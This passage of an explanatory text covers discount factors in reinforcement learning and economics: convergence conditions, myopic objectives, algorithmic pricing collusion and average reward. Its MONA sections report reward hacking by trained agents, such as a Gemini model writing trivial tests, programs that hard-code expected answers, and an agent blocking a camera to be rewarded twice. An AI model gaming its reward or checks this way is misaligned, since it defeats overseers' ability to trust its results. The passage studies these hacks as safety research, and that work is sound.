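If c is 0.1, the only solution is V = −1, because waiting only adds to the cost of leaving. Yet the operator isn't a contraction, because it turns guesses of 5 and 3 into 4.9 and 2.9, which are just as far apart. Starting from 5, value iteration lowers the guess by 0.1 per iteration and reaches −1 after 60.

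Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that value iteration converges in general if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from some starting state. Proving a convergence rate usually requires stronger conditions. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that guaranteed termination under the optimal policy may not be enough to establish a rate, whereas the contraction under a weighted distance holds when all stationary policies are proper.

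If waiting has zero reward, the equation becomes V = max(−1, V), and every number from −1 up solves it. The best total reward is 0, from waiting forever, while the best total among policies that leave is −1. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proves a general version for non-negative costs and possibly infinitely many states. Within a suitable class of functions, the lowest cost over all policies is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, and the lowest cost over proper policies is the largest. Value iteration may converge to either one, depending on the starting guess. In this example, where cost is the negative of reward, a cost guess of 0 stays at 0, and any guess of 1 or more goes to 1.

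The undiscounted equation can therefore leave the modeller to decide whether never finishing is acceptable. A discount factor below 1 settles the question. If waiting is free, the equation V = max(−1, γV) has only the solution 0, so the robot never leaves.

### Discount factors that vary with the state

Macroeconomists often let the discount factor β change over time, and sometimes they need it to exceed 1. One reason is to study the limit on how far below zero central banks can cut interest rates. This requires a shock that makes households want to save so much that the rate would have to turn negative, and a temporary rise in patience does this. A household is content to keep its consumption constant when the real interest rate is 1/β − 1, which is about −2% at β = 1.02.

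Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo used this value in a 2011 study of how much government spending raises output. Stachurski and Zhang cite the study as a case the standard theory excludes, because the Bellman operator can widen the gap between two guesses while the shock lasts.

Eventual discounting replaces the requirement that the discount factor be below 1 at every step with a condition on the product of the factors over several steps. If β_t is the discount factor at step t, a reward at step n has the weight β_0 β_1 … β_{n−1}. Eventual discounting holds if, for some n, the expected value of this product is below 1 from every starting state. With a constant factor, this is the usual requirement that β be below 1. If the factor is drawn independently at each step, its mean must be below 1.

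When eventual discounting holds and rewards are bounded, applying the operator n times is a contraction, even if applying it once is not. The Bellman equation then has a unique bounded solution, under mild continuity conditions that finite problems always meet. An optimal policy also exists, and value iteration and policy iteration converge. The argument resembles the one for tasks that end, where the operator may also need several applications to shrink the largest gap between two value functions.

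A modeller can check eventual discounting without searching for n when the discount factor depends on a state that takes finitely many values and that the household can't influence. The modeller builds a matrix B by multiplying each transition probability p_ij, from state i to state j, by the discount factor β_i of the starting state. Applying B to a vector of ones n times gives the expected n-step weights from each starting state. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius of B is below 1.

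In the model of Christiano and colleagues, the discount factor stays at 1.02 with probability p each period and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The eigenvalues of B are 1.02p and that lower value. The largest p they consider is 0.82, which makes the first eigenvalue 0.836, so the condition holds. It would fail only if p reached about 0.98. The end of the shock works like random stopping, because the weights keep growing only if the shock continues.

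The spectral radius can be much closer to 1. Stachurski and Zhang calculate a value of 0.9996 for a 2019 model of interest-rate policy by Timothy Hills, Taisuke Nakata and Sebastian Schmidt, in which the discount factor regularly exceeds 1.

### Why persistence matters

Suppose households have a discount factor of 0.90 in normal times and 1.02 in patient times. A normal period is followed by another normal one with probability 0.9, and a patient period is equally likely to be followed by either. The transition rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so

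B = [0.81, 0.09; 0.51, 0.51]

The spectral radius is about 0.92. From the patient state, the expected weight is 1.02 after one step and 0.979 after two. From the normal state, it is 0.90 after one step and 0.821 after two. Both two-step weights are below one, so two steps are enough for eventual discounting. A reward of 1 every period is worth 12.3 to a household that starts in the normal state and 14.8 to one that starts in the patient state.

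Changing the second row to (0.01, 0.99) makes patient spells last much longer and raises the spectral radius to about 1.014. Expected weights then eventually grow by about 1.4% a step, so a reward of 1 every period has an infinite expected value. The Bellman equation still has a finite solution, but its values are about −29 and −72, and a stream of positive rewards cannot have a negative value. A modeller who solved the equation without checking the spectral radius would therefore get finite but meaningless values.

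Changing the second row also makes patient periods much more common, which raises the average discount factor. The last two rows of the following table separate these effects by holding the share of patient periods at one half.

| Chance of staying normal | Chance of staying patient | Share of patient periods | Average factor | Spectral radius | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.92 | 0.92 | holds |
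| 0.9 | 0.99 | 91% | 1.009 | 1.014 | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 | holds |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.011 | fails |

With an average factor of 0.96, the condition can hold or fail. If the two states are equally common and equally likely to continue, it fails once the chance of continuing reaches about 0.976. Factors above 1 compound during long patient spells, which strongly affect the expected value of the product. In the last row, the weight on the distant future goes to zero along almost every history, because equal numbers of the two factors multiply to less than 1. Its expected value still grows because of rare histories with very long patient spells.

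Stachurski and Zhang find the same sensitivity when the logarithm of the discount factor drifts continuously around its mean. In one of their examples, the typical discount factor is about 0.95, and raising the persistence of the shocks from 0.90 to 0.94 increases the long-run growth factor of the expected weights from 0.970 to 1.006.

Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, reaches the condition by a shorter route for problems with finitely many shock states. Instead of one distance between two guesses, Toda keeps a list of distances, with one entry for each shock state. The Bellman operator then satisfies

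d(TV, TW) ≤ B d(V, W)

in every entry of the list. Repeating the operator n times replaces B with Bⁿ, which goes to zero when the spectral radius is below 1. The rest of the proof follows Banach's, and a 1964 theorem of A. I. Perov covers it. Toda also generalises Blackwell's discounting condition, with a list of constants c in place of a single one: T(V + c) ≤ TV + Bc. In this version the discount factor can depend on the next state as well as the current one.

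The spectral radius condition is hard to weaken. Stachurski and Zhang show that when every reward lies between two positive numbers and standard regularity conditions hold, the expected total is finite if and only if the spectral radius is below 1. A weaker condition would have to restrict the rewards, for example by requiring them to end or shrink.

### Rewards that grow

The contraction proof also assumed that rewards are bounded, but rewards in economic models of growth are often unbounded. If a reward starts at 1 and doubles every step, a discount factor of 0.9 gives discounted rewards of 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, and their sum is infinite.

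Utility usually grows more slowly than consumption. Many economists use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ), for σ other than 1

The parameter σ (sigma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, each period's utility is (1+g)^(1−σ) times the previous one. Discounted utility is therefore a geometric series with the ratio

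β(1+g)^(1−σ)

and its sum is finite when this ratio is below 1. The ratio works as an effective discount factor. At σ = 1, where utility is logarithmic, the requirement is simply β < 1.

Growth makes convergence harder when σ is below 1, because utility is then positive and rises without limit. When σ is above 1, utility is negative and rises towards zero, so growth makes later terms smaller in magnitude and convergence easier.

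| β | Growth g | σ | β(1+g)^(1−σ) | Sum of utilities | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 3 | 0.971 | converges | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.5 | 1.005 | diverges | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | −2% | 3 | 1.031 | diverges | −4.9% |
| 1.01 | 0% | any | 1.01 | diverges | −1.0% |

The first row has a discount factor above 1 and a finite sum, while the second has a factor below 1 and an infinite sum. In the third row, consumption shrinks, so utility becomes more negative each period, faster than β can offset.

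Narayana Kocherlakota showed in 1990 that a growing economy can have an equilibrium even if its households have a β above 1. The interest rate explains how. A household is content with its consumption path when giving up a little now and receiving it back with interest next period leaves it no better off. With steady growth, this requires

1 + r = (1+g)^σ / β

In the first row of the table, r is about 5.1%. These households give next year's utility slightly more weight than this year's. But because they expect to be richer next year, they value a small addition to consumption then only about 95% as much as the same addition now, so they will postpone consumption only if they earn interest.

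Substituting r into the convergence condition gives (1+g)/(1+r) < 1, so the interest rate must exceed the growth rate. If it does, the household's future income has a finite present value. In the second row of the table, r is below g, so income has an infinite present value even though β is only 0.99.

The same calculation shows why an estimate of β above 1 need not be a mistake. Steady growth of 2% and an interest rate of 5.1% fit β = 1.01 with σ = 3 and β = 0.971 with σ = 1 equally well. Both pairs give an effective discount factor of 0.971. Data on average growth and interest rates alone can identify the effective discount factor, but not β.

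When households choose how fast their consumption grows, a condition on one growth path isn't enough. In 1998, Fernando Alvarez and Nancy Stokey gave a condition for problems in which multiplying the state by k multiplies the reward by k^θ, with 0 < θ ≤ 1. They require α^θ β < 1, where α is the fastest possible growth factor of the state. For a saver with σ = 0.5 who can earn 5% a year, θ is 0.5 and α is 1.05. The product α^θ β is then about 1.014 if β is 0.99, which violates the condition, and about 0.994 if β is 0.97, which satisfies it.

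Stachurski and Zhang extend this condition to discount factors and growth limits that vary with the state. In their proof, they measure the gap between two value functions relative to the size of the state raised to the power θ. As in Tseng's method, a gap gets less weight in states where large values are normal.

A single matrix can combine discounting with variable growth. Toda considers an asset whose dividend growth depends on the state of the economy. Each entry of the matrix B is the product of a transition probability, the factor by which investors discount a payment in that transition, and the growth factor of dividends. The asset's price-dividend ratio is finite if and only if the spectral radius of B is below 1.

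If dividends equal consumption and investors have constant relative risk aversion, each entry is p_ij β(1+g_ij)^(1−σ), where g_ij is the growth rate when the economy moves from state i to state j. In an example that again uses β = 1.01 and σ = 3, growth is either 5% or −1%, and the two rates are equally common. If growth is independent from year to year, the spectral radius is about 0.973 and the price is finite. If each year has a 99% chance of repeating the previous year's growth rate, the spectral radius is about 1.021 and no finite price exists, although growth still averages 2%.

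## A discount factor of zero: learning from immediate reward only

The difficulties near γ = 1 all come from rewards in the distant future. At γ = 0 those rewards have no weight, and the Bellman equation shrinks to

V(s) = max over a of r(s, a)

The sum over next states drops out, along with the transition probabilities, so the value of a state is the best reward available on the next step. A saver with β = 0 therefore spends everything today.

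A learner that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After receiving a reward R and landing in state s′, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

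The target contains another estimate, the one for the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it is how the effect of a delayed reward gradually reaches the earlier actions that led to it. At γ = 0 the rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R − Q(s, a)]

If α is 1/n on the n-th visit, Q(s, a) is the average of the immediate rewards for taking action a in state s, and rewards from later states don't affect it. A delivery robot that skips the charger and runs out of power ten steps later learns that an empty battery is unrewarding, but not that skipping the charger was a mistake.

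The learner must still average out the noise in the rewards and explore. Suppose one corridor gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2, and the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both. If it tries the worse corridor first, that estimate rises above 0, and a robot that always picks the highest estimate will then never try the better one. A common remedy is to pick an action at random on, say, 10% of steps, so that the robot tries each corridor at least 5% of the time.

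The myopic objective gives no reason for these random choices, because the information they provide can increase rewards only on later steps, which have zero weight. Exploration has to come from the designer, who cares how the robot performs over many steps even though each return covers just one.

With γ = 0, the problem is essentially a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, picks an action, and receives the reward for that action alone. In a standard contextual bandit, the learner's actions don't affect which contexts arrive. A robot with γ = 0 still moves around the building, so its actions affect which states it visits and collects data about, but not which action counts as best in each state.

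### When the immediate reward is enough

Ignoring the future costs nothing if actions have no influence on it. When the next state depends only on the current state, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)

The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal for every γ. This holds for a website that picks a headline for each new visitor, unless its headlines gradually change who visits or what visitors like.

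Myopic choice is also optimal if the reward already contains the value of the future. Take a problem with any discount factor γ, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where V* is the optimal value function of the original problem. The action with the highest r̃ is the one that attains the maximum in the original Bellman equation, so a learner that looks only at r̃ on the next step behaves optimally. In the two-loop problem at γ = 0.9, for instance, r̃ would be 11.9 for setting out on the long loop and 10.3 for the short one.

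The value function V_π of some other policy π can replace V*. Choosing the best action is then one round of policy iteration, so the resulting policy is at least as good as π in every state.

A learner with a higher discount factor can learn the wrong behaviour from such a reward, because it counts the same future more than once. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 1 for each step towards its charger and 0 for each step away, and the episode ends when the robot docks. With γ = 0, the robot always moves closer. With a higher γ, a robot one step from the charger can earn 1 by docking, or a discounted total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ²), by stepping back and forth forever. When γ is above about 0.618, this total exceeds 1 and the robot never docks.

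### What counts as a step

When training a language model, the designer can choose what counts as a step, and therefore which rewards are immediate. Such a model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe three options in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents. An action can be a single token, a whole response, or a whole interaction with several responses.

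Suppose a model gives three responses of 500 tokens each and receives a single reward at the end.

| One action is | Steps in the episode | What gets credit for the reward at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a token | 1,500 | the last token |
| a response | 3 | the last response |
| the whole interaction | 1 | all three responses |

When a model answers a single maths question, the response is the whole episode. The return equals the reward because there are no later rewards for γ to discount, so values of 0, 0.9 and 1 all give the same objective. Liu and colleagues note that the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. The model can still plan, because a response may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the answer, and the reward applies to all of them.

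Treating a longer interaction as one action also leaves a single step, but every response inside it then shares the same undiscounted reward. This amounts to γ = 1 between responses and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Liu and colleagues show the effect of discounting between responses with a game in which a model must find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. They made each guess a separate step and trained the model with several discount factors. Smaller factors led to fewer guesses, approaching the roughly 5.6 (log₂ 50) that the model can reach only by halving the range each time.

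### Myopic optimization with a far-sighted reward

If a learner gets no credit for later rewards, training gives it no reason to set them up. Some AI safety researchers want to use this against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

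Their target is multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that achieve nothing separately. An agent might, for example, tamper with a sensor and later exploit the faulty reading. In each state, MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the ordinary immediate reward, and r^A is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The formula has the same form as r̃, but uses the overseer's forecast instead of the true future value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the forecast is ideal. They also prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. However, the agent can still gain by making the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

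In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output, and then a program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

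Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on these rewards both with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Ordinary training credits the choice of tests with the rewards for both the tests and the program, while MONA credits it with the reward for the tests alone. Easy tests raise the program's reward without lowering their own, so only ordinary training encourages them.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more training reward, but the MONA models did better on separate tests that they had not written.

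The task was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA also left single-step hacks possible. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post that the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. This hack doesn't depend on the earlier step, so a myopic objective doesn't discourage it. The length penalty did, because such programs are long.

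### Camera Dropbox and the optimization horizon

Camera Dropbox is a simpler problem with longer episodes. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The episode also ends if a camera detects a box going into the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in, which earns the reward twice.

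Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer, and varied the number of steps, M, over which the agent optimised. M rounds of value iteration, starting from values of zero, give the best total over M steps. M = 1 is MONA, and M = 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole episode.

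With accurate approval, the agent with M = 1 did not block the camera, and hacking became more common as M increased. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

The range of safe horizons depended on the hack. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could optimise over more steps without learning to block it. This is of limited help to a designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

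Increasing M also differs from increasing γ. An M-step objective gives full weight to the first M rewards and none to the rest, while a positive γ gives every reward some weight. The two objectives are the same when M is 1 and γ is 0.

Optimising over a longer horizon does not always earn an agent more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that optimises over one step earns 91 in total, while one that optimises over two steps earns −91. The two-step agent takes a path that gives more reward over those two steps but much less afterwards. Only optimising over the full episode guarantees the highest total.

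They also trained neural networks on the task. Ordinary training again led to camera-blocking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. MONA also removed the hack from a network that began training already blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data DeepMind released for the neural-network experiment. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but only by checking the original data, not through an independent training run of the same size.

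Heath's training code follows the original in setting γ to 1. Training with MONA is still myopic because the program splits each episode into one-step pieces before it updates the network. Each piece contains a single reward, so the discount factor has no effect.

### Where the approval comes from

The approval can reintroduce everything that γ = 0 removed. Suppose an overseer lets the current policy π finish the episode after an action and uses the measured return as the approval for that action. The agent then maximises its immediate reward plus the future value of π, which is a round of policy iteration on the original reward. If blocking the camera leads to a second reward, its approval will include that reward.

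Farquhar and colleagues therefore require approval to depend on how good an action looks in advance, not on what happens after the agent takes it. In the safest of the methods they describe, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end of the range, the overseer observes the real outcome, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. In a simulated loan-decision task, hacking returned when approval came from letting a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result.

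This requirement limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 of their second game, which top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it. The agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If the approval is an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the policy-iteration argument above. Because MONA limits what an agent can learn, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the AI systems of the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

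An overseer also needs a way to produce the approval. In Camera Dropbox, the value function came from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run with calibrated classifiers showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

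That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced more of the intended behaviour, or more hacking. An agent that usually fails at the task also has little opportunity to hack it, so the hacking rate of zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Does a myopic objective make a myopic agent?

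The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already questioned this approach in 2020, in *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. His main point was that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic thinking. If approval reflects an action's true long-term value, an agent has to predict long-term consequences to know which action will earn the most approval.

Ngo also argued that any approval function has an equivalent ordinary reward. Given approval M(s, a) and any discount factor γ, define

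R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for action values, with R as the reward and M as the solution. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R therefore makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximises M. The discount factor of the training objective does not by itself determine how far-sighted the resulting behaviour is.

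The equivalence assumes that both functions are exactly right, but mistakes in them have different effects. If R is too high in one state, an agent with γ near 1 may head for that state from many steps away. If M is too high for one action, a myopic agent makes a mistake only in the state where that action looks best. This is the strongest reason to prefer approval, but it depends on the mistakes being isolated, and Ngo doubted that they would be. An overseer who wrongly thinks an outcome is good is likely to approve of every step towards it.

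Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Ngo's concern in their post. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model that acquired goals in some other way could still reason about its own future and take a single action that commits it to a longer plan. They consider this a reasonable worry but not inevitable. Their experiments can't settle the matter because they test whether training teaches a multi-step hack, not whether a model with its own goals would carry one out.

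### The critical discount factor for cooperation

In economics, the usual example of behaviour that depends on the future is cooperation between rivals. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every period. If both choose high, each earns 3. If both choose low, each earns 1. If one undercuts the other, the one with the low price earns 5 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the low price earns a seller more in the current period whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both chose high.

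If the game goes on forever, a threat can keep prices high. Suppose both sellers charge the high price until someone undercuts, and the low price forever after that. Keeping to the high price is worth 3/(1−γ). Undercutting earns 5 once and then 1 per period, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Multiplying both amounts by 1−γ shows that a seller has no reason to undercut when

3 ≥ 5(1−γ) + γ

or γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.6, keeping to the high price is worth 7.5 and undercutting 6.5. At γ = 0.4, the values are 5 and about 5.67.

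No harsher punishment is possible, since a seller can always earn at least 1 by charging the low price. So 0.5 is the critical discount factor, below which the sellers cannot sustain high prices in every period. Shorter punishments require a higher discount factor. If low prices last for n periods and then both sellers return to the high price, the gain of 2 from undercutting must not exceed the later loss of 2(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ). So γ must be at least 0.544 for three periods of punishment, 0.618 for two, and 1 for one.

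At γ = 0, no threat can work, because every punishment comes later. Sellers who know the payoffs will therefore charge the low price in every period, as they would if they played only once.

### Pricing algorithms that learn

Pricing algorithms may have to learn the payoffs by trying different prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They sustained the high prices with strategies like the threats above, with a finite period of punishment and then a gradual return to cooperation. The result also held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

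In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that when pricing algorithms put no weight on future profits, their prices depend on how they learn. In synchronous learning, an algorithm also calculates what it would have earned at other prices and updates all its estimates, which led to competitive prices. In asynchronous learning, it updates only the estimate for the price it charged, which could lead to prices close to those of a monopoly. This suggests that threats are not the only source of high prices, because if they were, prices should fall to the competitive level as the discount factor approaches 0.

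The two-price game shows how this can happen. Let both sellers have γ = 0 and no memory of past prices. Each charges the price with the higher estimated profit, then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it received. The initial estimates are higher than any possible profit, so each seller eventually tries both prices. Seller A starts with estimates of 8 for the high price and 7 for the low price, and seller B starts with the reverse.

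| Period | A's price and profit | B's price and profit | A's new estimates (high, low) | B's new estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, 0 | low, 5 | 4, 7 | 7, 6.5 |
| 2 | low, 5 | high, 0 | 4, 6 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| 3 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 4, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.75 |
| 4 | high, 0 | low, 5 | 2, 3.5 | 3.5, 4.38 |
| 5 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 2, 2.25 | 3.5, 2.69 |
| 6 | low, 5 | high, 0 | 2, 3.63 | 1.75, 2.69 |
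| 7 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 2, 2.31 | 1.75, 1.84 |
| 8 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 2, 1.66 | 1.75, 1.42 |
| 9 | high, 3 | high, 3 | 2.5, 1.66 | 2.38, 1.42 |

While both sellers charged the low price, their estimates for it fell towards 1, but their estimates for the high price did not change. In period 9 both switched to the high price, and each earned 3. That profit keeps them at the high price forever, so neither discovers that undercutting would now earn 5.

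With synchronous learning, this cannot last. Each seller now updates its estimates for both prices using what each would have earned against the rival's price, and the low price always earns 1 or 2 more. From the same starting estimates, both sellers charge the low price from period 3 on.

The high prices in the example aren't sustained by a threat of punishment. Suppose both sellers' estimates for the high price have settled at 3, and seller A then cuts its price once. Seller B's estimate for the high price drops to 1.5, still above its estimate of 1.42 for the low price, so B keeps its price high in the next period. A has learned that undercutting is profitable and does it again. Seven periods after the first cut, both sellers are charging the low price, and they never return to the high one. If a threat had sustained the high prices, B would have punished the cut and prices would then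 have recovered, as they did in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues.

Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, responded to Asker and colleagues by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. They attribute the difference to exploration, which was random in the earlier literature and mechanical in Asker and colleagues' algorithms. They argue that asynchronous algorithms with random exploration learn genuinely collusive strategies. Exploration in the two-price example is mechanical, since a seller tries a price only because its estimate for that price is still high. A random price cut, like A's single cut, would end the high prices.

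High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that pricing algorithms are looking ahead. A forced price cut is a better test, because it shows whether the rival punishes the cut and whether prices recover. The design of the learning process also affects prices at a given discount factor. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous algorithms changed their prices significantly. According to the abstract of a later version, which Pakes (2023) presented, perfect synchronous learning leads to competitive prices. To learn synchronously, a real seller would have to estimate how many customers it would have had at a price it never charged.

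## No discounting when the task never ends: average reward and Blackwell optimality

In a continuing task, the total reward at γ = 1 is usually infinite, as it was for both of the robot's loops. We can still compare such policies by their average reward per step.

### The average and the relative value

In 1960 Ronald Howard studied the natural replacement for the total, the average reward per step:

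g(s) = lim (1/T) E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T] as T → ∞

Here s is the starting state and the expectation is for a fixed policy. With bounded rewards and finitely many states, g is always finite. But it can't tell a learner which states are good to be in, because a policy often has the same average from every state. For that, the theory uses the relative value h(s), also called the bias, which adds up how far the rewards from s onwards exceed or fall short of the average:

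h(s) = E[(R_1 − g) + (R_2 − g) + (R_3 − g) + …]

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a cycle. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3, and moving from B to C or from C to A gives 0, so g is 1. Starting from A, the running total of reward minus 1 is 2, 1, 0, repeating. Because the running total never converges, h(A) is its average over the cycle, which is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

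Separating the first step from the rest gives an equation for h:

h(s) + g = r(s) + Σ p(s′ | s) h(s′), or in matrix form h + g = r + Ph

At A, for instance, 1 + 1 = 3 + (−1). The values 11, 9 and 10 solve the equation as well as 1, −1 and 0 do, because h is fixed only up to a constant. The same constant prevents the Bellman operator from being a contraction at γ = 1, but it is harmless here because only differences in h affect the choice of action. A common way to fix the constant is to require that h average to zero over the states the policy visits in the long run, as the first set of values does in the cycle.

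The equation for the best policy has a maximum over actions on the right-hand side, like the ordinary Bellman equation:

h(s) + g = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

### When a policy can settle in different places

So far g has been a single number. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain when this is justified. A policy is unichain if it always ends up in the same set of states, which it then keeps revisiting, and multichain if it can end up in one of several such sets. A unichain policy has the same average from every starting state. A multichain policy can have a different average in each set, so g becomes a list with one entry per state, and the theory needs two equations:

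g = Pg and h + g = r + Ph

Each set now has its own free constant in h. For example, a robot might face two one-way doors, one to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step and one to a room that gives 2. Comparing the rooms' relative values is meaningless, because either can be shifted without the other. The robot has to compare the average rewards first.

The average can also jump when a policy changes very slightly. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, but on each step it has a probability δ of slipping into a pit with no reward and no exit. The average is 1 if δ is 0, but it is 0 if δ is one in a billion, because the robot eventually falls in. The discounted value, 1/(1−γ(1−δ)), barely changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient, since these methods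 improve a policy in small steps.

Checking whether every policy in a problem is unichain is NP-hard, so no efficient general test is known. Many analyses make the weaker assumption that the problem is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best achievable average is then the same from every starting state, even if some policies are multichain.

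### The expansion around γ = 1

The average and the relative value also explain what happens to discounted values as γ approaches 1. Take a policy with the same average from every state, and split each reward into g and r − g. The constant part contributes g + γg + γ²g + …, which is g/(1−γ). For the remainder, the equation for h gives r − g = h − Ph, so

V_γ − g/(1−γ) = Σ γ^t P^t (h − Ph) = h − (1−γ) Σ γ^t P^(t+1) h, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

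The second equality holds because each P^t h after the first appears twice in the sum, once with weight γ^t and once with weight −γ^(t−1), and these nearly cancel. The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the relative values that the policy expects to meet later. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over more and more steps, and this average approaches the long-run average of h, which is zero. Hence

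V_γ(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + a term that vanishes as γ → 1

David Blackwell published this result in 1962. In the three-state cycle it gives the following values.

| Discount factor γ | Values of A, B and C | g/(1−γ) | Values minus g/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 5 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 10 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 99.00, 100.00 | 100 | 1.01, −1.00, 0.00 |
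| approaching 1 | grow without limit | grows without limit | approach 1, −1, 0 |

Values grow without bound as γ approaches 1 because the first term of the expansion is the average reward, g, multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ turns this term into g, and the other terms go to zero as γ approaches 1, so (1−γ)V_γ tends to g. Dewanto and Gallagher also show that averaging V_γ over the states a policy visits in the long run gives exactly g/(1−γ) for every γ below 1, so any objective based on that average ranks policies the same way whatever the discount factor.

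In the two-loop problem, the relative value of the base is −2 under the short loop and −9 under the long one, because the robot has to wait for its reward. Near γ = 1, the short loop is worth about 1/(1−γ) − 2 and the long loop about 2/(1−γ) − 9. The long loop's constant term is 7 lower, but its value grows by 1 more for each extra step of effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the approximation predicts a tie at a horizon of 7 steps. The true figure is about 5, because the approximation omits a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1 but is still sizeable at such short horizons. At γ = 0.99 the approximation gives 98 and 191, almost exactly the true values.

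### What the average leaves out

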